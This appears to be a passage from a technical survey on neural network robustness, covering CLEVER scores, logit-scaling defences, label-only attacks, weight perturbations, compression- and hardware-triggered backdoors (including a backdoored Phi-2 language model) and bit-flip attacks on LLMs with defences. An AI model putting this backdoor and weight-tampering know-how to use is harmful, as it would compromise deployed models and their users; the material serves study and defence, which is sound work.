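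The maximum over the ball is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derive an upper limit on it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, where they can bound the slope of each hidden unit separately. An upper limit is safe to use because a larger denominator only makes the guarantee smaller. In their tests on one-hidden-layer networks, this local limit gave guarantees up to eight times larger than those from a simpler bound on the gradient difference over the whole input space. The computation grows quickly with depth because it has to treat nearly every path through the network separately.

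### CLEVER and its critics

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the maximum by sampling instead. Their score, CLEVER, applies to large networks, and they extend the theorem to ReLU networks, which aren't differentiable everywhere. For one target class, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, and compute the norm of the gradient difference at each.
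2. Record the largest norm in the batch, and repeat for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has an upper limit, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
4. Divide the logit gap by that limit, and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, the study of how the largest of many random values behaves. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describes the method as estimating a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the logit gap near the input.

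The whole procedure takes 512,000 gradients per image and target. Weng and colleagues compared the l2 scores with the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found for random target classes on ImageNet:

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack perturbation | Images where the score was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
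| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

For the images in the last column, the attack changed the label with a perturbation smaller than the score, so the score wasn't a lower bound. Weng and colleagues say that the perturbation size and the score differed only slightly in these cases on Inception-v3. But nobody could have identified the wrong scores without running the attack.

Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary fragile network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels. Almost every sampled point lies on a flat step, where the gradient is zero, so the network's CLEVER score is extremely high. The theorem doesn't cover functions that jump, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies its conditions. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples almost always miss them. If a sample does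 land on one, the enormous gradient there makes the score very small. The estimate can therefore be far too high or far too low.

Goodfellow also points out that saturated hidden units can have the same effect as a staircase, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A tester who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed.

In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, argue that the score is computed from logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and that sampling a whole ball helps it escape local distortions. They also stress that CLEVER is for designers, who know how their network processes its input and can therefore apply BPDA to a staircase function. With BPDA, neither colour reduction nor JPEG compression made a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet look more robust. The average score for random targets fell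 from 0.356 without a transformation to 0.262 when colours were reduced from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.278 after JPEG compression.

This is a good answer to the staircase example if the tester knows the staircase is there. But the estimate is still not a bound, and the warning is still missing. CLEVER is best reported as an estimated lower bound, alongside the results of attacks.

### Random logit scaling

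Some defences alter only the scores outsiders see. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at every query. This disrupts black-box attacks that rely on the scores. Square Attack, for example, keeps a change to the image if the correct class's lead shrinks, and a random factor can make the lead appear to shrink or grow.

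On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on every image when there was no defence. It succeeded on 59.85% of images when the defence used factors between 0.5 and 10, and on 43.05% when the factors were between 0.5 and 1,000.

Every factor is positive, so the highest logit stays the highest, every input keeps its label, and the decision boundary doesn't move. The images on which the attack now fails still have adversarial perturbations within the budget, because the same attack found one for each of them on the undefended network.

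This defence doesn't change the logit ratio as long as the gap and the gradients come from the same forward pass, because their factors cancel. If they come from separate passes, the factors don't cancel. In the three-class network, multiplying the gap by 0.5 and the gradients by 10 would change the distance from 0.4 to 0.02.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages the scores over ten queries at each step. This raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% for the narrow range of factors, but only from 36.34% to 42.53% for the wide one. A ratio of two logit gaps should work better, because it cancels the factor in a single query. At $(1, 1)$, for example, $(f_1 - f_2)/(f_1 - f_3)$ is 0.5 whatever the factor.

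The same paper shows that a defence of this type can quickly fail against an attacker who adapts to it. An earlier method, AAA, alters the reported scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave. Against AAA, Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images. A modified version that switched between lowering and raising the loss after every ten failed steps succeeded on 81.42%.

### Finding the normal from labels alone

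Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that random scaling does little against attacks that use only the predicted label. These attacks are also useful for checking gradients. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes one of them, HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from random samples and combines this with a binary search.

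The attack starts from a point $z$ on the boundary, adds $M$ small random vectors to it one at a time, and asks the model for each label. Wang, Lin and Wang (2022), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Based on Latin Hypercube Sampling*, write the estimate as

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i\, n_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if $z + \delta n_i$ has a wrong label and $-1$ otherwise, and $\delta$ is a small positive number. The parts of the vectors that run along the boundary tend to cancel, and the parts that cross it add up. The attack then steps in the estimated direction, searches back towards the original image for the boundary, and repeats.

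At the boundary point $(0.76, 1.32)$ in the three-class network, the directions $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lead into class 3, while $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ lead into class 1. Reversing the two that lead into class 1 and averaging all four gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which is only 8 degrees from the true normal, $(-0.6, 0.8)$.

GeoDA estimates the normal from labels in much the same way. It assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, so it moves the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes.

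These attacks need many queries. On a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an average l2 perturbation for HopSkipJump of 0.817 after 1,000 queries, 0.271 after 5,000 and 0.164 after 20,000. Their own version, which spreads the random vectors more evenly, reached 0.745, 0.235 and 0.158 at the same query counts. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, HopSkipJump's average was still 5.1 after 20,000 queries, while good gradient-based attacks need only about 0.1 on a normally trained ResNet-50.

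If a label-only attack finds a smaller perturbation than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack has failed, and gradient masking is a likely cause. If the label-only attack finds a larger perturbation, that is very little evidence that the gradient-based attack worked.

### Reporting a distance

A report should not present the linearised distance as a measured distance until an attack has confirmed it. A sound procedure has six steps:

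1. **State the conditions.** Give the norm, the valid input range and the budget or number of passes for each attack. Include any rounding, compression or randomness in the model under test.
2. **Check the label.** Run the final input through the complete model. For images, do this after rounding the pixels to whole colour levels.
3. **Search back along the perturbation.** FAB and SuperDeepFool already end with such a search, but DeepFool doesn't.
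4. **Compare attacks.** Use several restarts and include at least one attack that needs no gradients. Keep the smallest successful perturbation for each input. Carlini and Wagner also recommend testing adversarial images made on an undefended network.
5. **Plot robust accuracy against perturbation size.** Count inputs that the model already misclassifies as having distance zero, and count failed attacks as infinite distances.
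6. **Name the result correctly.** The smallest perturbation found is an upper bound on the distance.

The search in step 3 takes a few lines:

```python
def shorten(x, delta, steps=30):
    c, low, high = logits(x).argmax(), 0.0, 1.0
    assert logits(x + delta).argmax() != c      # step 2
    for _ in range(steps):
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if logits(x + mid * delta).argmax() == c:
            low = mid
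        else:
            high = mid
    return high * delta

shorten(x, torch.tensor([-0.6, 0.8]))           # about (-0.24, 0.32)
```

The point at the upper end of the search always has a new label, so the returned perturbation is valid. Testing a series of points before the search makes it less likely to miss an earlier crossing, as with the straight-line length.

Averaging perturbation size over only the successful attacks can make a weaker attack look better. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner ran the same MNIST attack on the hardest target class for each image, using either probabilities or logits in the objective. The version with probabilities succeeded in 18% of cases, with an average perturbation of 2.93. The version with logits succeeded every time, with an average of 6.03. The first average is less than half the second, but it leaves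 out the 82% of cases where the attack failed. Taking the median over all images, with failures counted as infinite, avoids this problem.

A lower bound on the distance to the boundary needs a proof, such as an exact solver's result or the ball guarantee with a proven limit on the gradient. Hein and Andriushchenko recommend routinely reporting guarantees alongside the usual performance measures. A report with both a lower and an upper bound can state a range. For the start at $(3, 2)$ outside the ellipse, the distance is between 0.88, from the ball guarantee, and 1.97, from FAB's perturbation.

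## Changing the weights instead of the input

An attacker who can alter a stored model can change its predictions without changing its inputs. The logits also depend on the weights, so they have a second Jacobian, with one column per weight. As with inputs, the size of the smallest weight change that flips one prediction is about the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients, here taken with respect to the weights.

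### The Jacobian with respect to the weights

Write $\theta$ for the vector of all the weights. The derivation is the same as for the input, except that the hyperplane on which the approximate logits of the predicted class $c$ and a rival $k$ are equal now lies in the space of weights. Its l2 distance from the current weights is

$$d_k = \frac{g_k}{\|\nabla_\theta f_k - \nabla_\theta f_c\|_2}.$$

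Backpropagation computes these gradients in the same backward pass as the gradient with respect to the input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a matrix $W$, and the gradient with respect to the layer's output is the vector $s$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $s z^\top$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $s_i z_j$.

In the three-class network at $(1, 1)$, the seed for class 3 minus class 1 is $(-1, 0, 1)$ and the hidden vector is $(1, 1, 0)$. Multiplying them gives the gradient difference for $W_2$. One step further back, the seed has become $(-3, 4, 0)$, and multiplying that by the input gives the gradient difference for $W_1$. In PyTorch, the only change is which arguments `jacrev` differentiates:

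```python
def logits_from(W1, W2):
    return W2 @ torch.relu(W1 @ x) + b

J1, J2 = jacrev(logits_from, argnums=(0, 1))(W1, W2)
z = logits_from(W1, W2)
gap = z[0] - z                                # 0, 1, 2
gap / (J2 - J2[0]).flatten(1).norm(dim=1)     # nan, 0.5, 1.0
gap / (J1 - J1[0]).flatten(1).norm(dim=1)     # nan, 0.71, 0.28
```

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with ten classes the full Jacobian takes about 440 megabytes for a single image. As in input space, one can instead compute the gradient differences one at a time and keep only their norms.

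### A different threat

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged. To attack the weights, an attacker needs a way to write to the model, such as a tampered download or a fault in the computer's memory, and the change then affects every input until someone restores a clean copy. The attacker is usually limited by how many stored bits they can change and how much other behaviour they can disturb before somebody notices, and doesn't have to keep an image looking natural or its pixels within range.

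An evasion attack can push accuracy to 0% because it alters each image separately. An attack on the weights uses one altered model for all inputs. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, point out that this model has to misclassify every class at once, so they aim for the accuracy of random guessing.

### The last layer

Suppose the attacker can change only $W_2$, not the biases. Class $k$'s logit depends only on row $k$ of $W_2$, and its gradient with respect to that row is the hidden vector $h$. The gradient of the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit therefore has $h$ in the rival's row, $-h$ in the predicted class's row and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|_2$ for every rival.

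At $(1, 1)$ the hidden vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the norm is 2. The gaps are 1 and 2, so class 2 is at a distance of 0.5 and class 3 is at a distance of 1. The smallest change adds 0.25 to the first two entries of class 2's row and subtracts 0.25 from the same entries of class 1's row, which makes both logits 2.5.

Because the denominator is the same for every rival, the class with the second-highest logit is always the nearest. In input space, class 3 was nearer, at a distance of 0.4. The estimate is also exact, because $h$ doesn't depend on $W_2$ and the logits are linear in $W_2$.

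Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, prove the general fact behind the equal norms: if only a final linear layer can change, $JJ^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. They use this to justify approximating $JJ^\top$ the same way for whole language models, but the approximation can be poor for earlier layers. In the first layer of the three-class network, for example, the squared lengths of the three rows of $J$ are 10, 8 and 52.

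| Weights that can change | Estimated distance to class 2 | Estimated distance to class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| $W_1$ only | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are exact here because no hidden unit switches before the boundary. The last row is approximate because the weights of the two layers are multiplied together. The step of length 0.27 slightly overshoots the boundary and leaves class 3 ahead by 0.005.

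These distances depend on how the weights are scaled across layers. Multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves every logit unchanged, but the last-layer distance to class 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the first-layer distance to class 3 rises from 0.28 to 2.8. Dividing each distance by the norm of that layer's weights removes this dependence. The smallest change that flips the prediction is then about 8% of the norm of $W_2$ or 11% of the norm of $W_1$, so the last layer now needs the smaller change instead of the first.

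### Flipping one input and keeping the others

The last-layer change also affects other inputs. At $(1.5, 1)$ the logits are 4, 3 and 0.5, so the label is class 1. After the change, the first two logits are 3.375 and 3.625, and the label changes to class 2.

To prevent this, the attacker can require the logits of the other inputs to stay the same. Each of those logits adds a constraint: its row of the weight Jacobian, multiplied by the weight change $\Delta$, must equal zero. Stacking these rows under the gradient difference of the target input gives a system $M\Delta = g$, which the least-norm formula for several constraints solves. If all three logits at the input $(1.5, 1)$ must stay fixed, the smallest change to $W_2$ adds $(-1, 1.5, 0)$ to class 2's row and subtracts it from class 1's. Its norm is 2.55, about five times the norm of 0.5 without the constraints.

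Sometimes no solution exists. Suppose the attacker also wants to fix the logits at $(1, 2)$, where the hidden vector is $(1, 2, 0)$. The target's hidden vector is a combination of the two others:

$$(1, 1, 0) = 0.5\,(1.5, 1, 0) + 0.25\,(1, 2, 0).$$

Any change to $W_2$ that has no effect on the two fixed inputs therefore has no effect on the target. In general, the system has no solution when the target's row is a linear combination of the fixed rows. The final layer of a ResNet-18 takes 512 features, so 512 fixed inputs with independent feature vectors leave no freedom to change that layer. Changing the whole network allows far more freedom. Fixing ten logits for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives 500,000 equations in 11 million unknowns, though the solution may be too large for the linear approximation to hold.

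Requiring the other two inputs to keep their exact logits is also stricter than an attacker needs. If they only have to keep their labels, the constraints become inequalities, and a weight change of norm 0.71 brings $(1, 1)$ to the boundary without pushing either of them across it.

### The theory of minimal weight changes

Evans and Tanner (2026) study how large a weight change must be to alter a prediction in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. Their output margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. When the input is correctly classified, this is the logit gap to the runner-up.

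Their exact result concerns one layer. Choose the logits the network should produce, and work backwards through the later layers to find what this layer would have to output. Call the required change in its output $D$, with one column per input, and collect the layer's inputs in a matrix $Z$. The smallest weight change is

$$\Delta W = D Z^{+},$$

where $Z^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-norm solution if there is one and the closest compromise if there isn't. For one input $z$, the size of the change is $\|D\|_2 / \|z\|_2$. The theorem requires the later layers to be invertible near the current point, which rules out many ReLU networks and anything with pooling after the layer.

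They tested this on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. They set the target logits so that the top two moved just past a tie and the others stayed the same. They then trained one layer at a time to flip the label, using three penalty strengths to limit the size of the change.

| Layer | Theoretical minimum | Smallest trained change that flipped the label |
|---|---|---|
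| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

No successful change was smaller than the theoretical value. But the theorem gives the smallest change that produces one chosen set of logits, and another set might flip the label with a smaller change. For the first layer of the three-class network, the same calculation gives a change of 1.29, but a change of 0.28 is enough to reach class 3. The theoretical values are therefore reliable lower bounds only in the last layer, where leaving the other logits unchanged is the best choice.

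Their second result is a lower bound for changes to any number of layers. If the logits move by at most $L$ per unit of weight change, a change that flips the label has an l2 norm of at least

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In the last layer, $L = \|h\|_2$, so the bound equals the exact distance. For a large network, Evans and Tanner estimate $L$ as the largest singular value of the weight Jacobian, which is the most that a weight change of length 1 can move the logits in the linear approximation. About ten rounds of a finite difference followed by a backward pass are enough to estimate it without computing the full matrix.

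Evans and Tanner applied the bound to a ResNet-18 with a hidden backdoor that pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) would activate. For one image with a margin of 2.55, the estimated $L$ was about 564, so any change to the weights with a norm below 0.0032 should have left the label the same. Pruning 10% of the weights made a change smaller than this. The label flipped only at 17%, where the change had a norm of 0.091, almost 30 times the bound. The bound is an estimate, although they call it a provable threshold, because an $L$ measured at one set of weights doesn't limit the slope at others.

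### Backdoors that compression activates

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. Evans and Tanner show that a user can activate a backdoor by applying low-rank compression to the model. In their experiments, the trigger is a white square in the corner of an image, and the full model ignores it. Low-rank compression writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, and drops those with the smallest $\sigma_i$.

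If the compression affects only the last layer, the loss of margin is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the vector with 1 at the predicted class, $-1$ at the runner-up and 0 elsewhere. Keeping $r$ pieces lowers the margin by

$$\sum_{i > r} \sigma_i\,(e \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot h),$$

and the label flips if this exceeds the margin. For one image with the trigger, the margin was 8.21, and dropping a single piece out of ten reduced it by 16.74. A clean image had a margin of 19.24 and lost only 6.00 after four pieces were gone. A small compression can therefore be harmless on clean images and decisive on triggered ones.

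| Network and data | Rank before and after | Trigger works before | Trigger works after | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10, 8 | 10.1% | 96.2% | 85.9% to 85.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10, 8 | 10.0% | 98.4% | 93.7% to 93.3% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 200, 190 | 0.7% | 99.4% | 58.3% to 57.2% |
| Phi-2, question answering | 2,560, 1,500 | 45.5% | 86.0% | 84.0% to 77.5% |

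The 10% on CIFAR-10 is chance level for ten classes. The attack on Phi-2, a small language model, was much cruder, since the trigger already worked nearly half the time before compression.

For Phi-2 they also used the same linear approximation, replacing the inverse of the later layers with the pseudoinverse of their Jacobian. They estimated from this that compression to a rank of about 1,900 would leave the outputs they checked unchanged, while the lower bound gave about 2,100. They describe this as a tool for finding sensitive layers, not as a certificate. That caution is justified, because when they compressed one matrix in every block of a backdoored Phi-2 to rank 2,000, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time.

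### When the hardware decides the label

Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the order affects the rounding. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Such differences are normally harmless because few inputs lie close enough to a decision boundary for them to change the predicted class.

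The attack deliberately places a chosen image close to a decision boundary by adjusting the weights until the image's two highest logits are almost equal. A penalty keeps the weights near their original values. The attack then searches for small modifications that make two devices assign the image different labels. Some of these only reorder the additions, and others flip a few bits in the weights.

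With 32-bit numbers, the average success rate for each of five GPU configurations was between 94% and 100% on three image networks, with one exception. Two A100 configurations gave identical results on a ResNet-18, so no backdoor could separate them. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy. On a vision transformer, moving the boundary alone was enough in 56% of cases, and the search for modifications raised this to 96%.

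The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four chosen images but was ineffective with larger sets. This fits the constraint argument above, since each extra image adds another near-tie that the same weights have to produce.

Möller and colleagues also tested countermeasures. Changing the batch size was unreliable. Running the model at mixed precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. A single step of further training on clean data left 6% working on the vision transformer, 0.3% on the ResNet and none on an EfficientNet. A tiny weight change is enough to move an input this close to the boundary clearly to one side, where all the devices agree.

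### Bit-flip attacks

A bit-flip attack corrupts a few of the bits that store the weights. It usually targets quantised models, which store each weight as a small integer. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by half its range, so the attack makes large changes to single weights, which the l2 distance describes poorly.

Rakin and colleagues rank the bits by the gradient of the loss, summed over a sample of 128 or 256 images, instead of by the gap between two logits on one image. In each layer they take the bit with the largest gradient and measure the loss after flipping it. They keep only the flip that raises the loss most, then recompute the gradients. As with words and other discrete features, they use the gradient to choose candidates and forward passes to test them.

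On ImageNet, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. AlexNet needed 17 flips, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 each.

Early layers were the most vulnerable in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Twenty bit flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while twenty in the last left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers, though they found the flips spread more evenly across layers in ResNets. Evans and Tanner found later layers more vulnerable in their five-layer network and in Phi-2. Rakin and colleagues measured how much a few large weight changes reduced accuracy on a whole test set, whereas Evans and Tanner measured the smallest l2 change to the weights needed to alter particular outputs, so neither result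 settles which layers most need protection.

Large language models are also vulnerable, but to different degrees. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped, one at a time, the 64 bits that each of several methods ranked highest. With the gradient ranking, 44 of the 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test by at least half, compared with three on Gemma-2-2B and none on Llama-2-7B. With AttentionBreaker, a method based on evolutionary search, the count was 62 on Mistral, one on Llama and none on Gemma.

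Gradients aren't always necessary. Quantised models keep some of their parameters at high precision, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that random bit flips in these parameters are far more destructive than random flips elsewhere. Within 64 flips, they reduced four language models to random guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, compared with at most 12.5% for flips spread over all the bits.

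### Defences against bit flips

Rakin and colleagues tried training a network on flipped bits, just as adversarial training uses perturbed images. It didn't help, which they attribute to the enormous number of bits an attacker can choose from.

Later defences have done much better. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) rotates a layer's inputs and weights together, which spreads out large input values but leaves the layer's output the same except for rounding. This helps because an error in one weight changes the output by the error times the input that the weight multiplies. Language models have a few inputs that are far larger than the rest, so a flip in a weight attached to one of them can ruin the model. For example, a rotation can turn $(10, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. The length is still 10, so the l2 distance to a flipped prediction doesn't change. But the largest entry is half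 as big, so the change in output from an error of a given size in any single weight is at most half the previous maximum.

They counted how many gradient-ranked flips it took to push a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, above 100. Eight undefended models took 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, two took 79 and 99, and the other six never crossed the threshold in the test's 100 flips. An existing rotation method, designed only to make quantisation more accurate, did equally well on five of the eight. The defence slowed prompt reading by 5% to 14% and text generation by up to 10%.

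Another approach is to repair the weights. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides an error-correcting code in the least important bits of robust layers and uses it to restore the most important bits of fragile ones. A secret key determines which weights share a block of the code, so that an attacker can't easily overload one block. After 500 gradient-ranked bit flips, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 10.1% accuracy, and the code restored it to 94.9%. A different attack reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a knowledge test from 70.0% to 37.0%, and the code restored it to 70.0%.

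These results assume that the flips hit only the protected layers and that the layers carrying the code stay intact. The code can protect about 48% of a model's weights before the other layers run out of room to store it. Rahaman and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the code. This attacker needed 23 times as many errors as on an undefended model to do the same damage.
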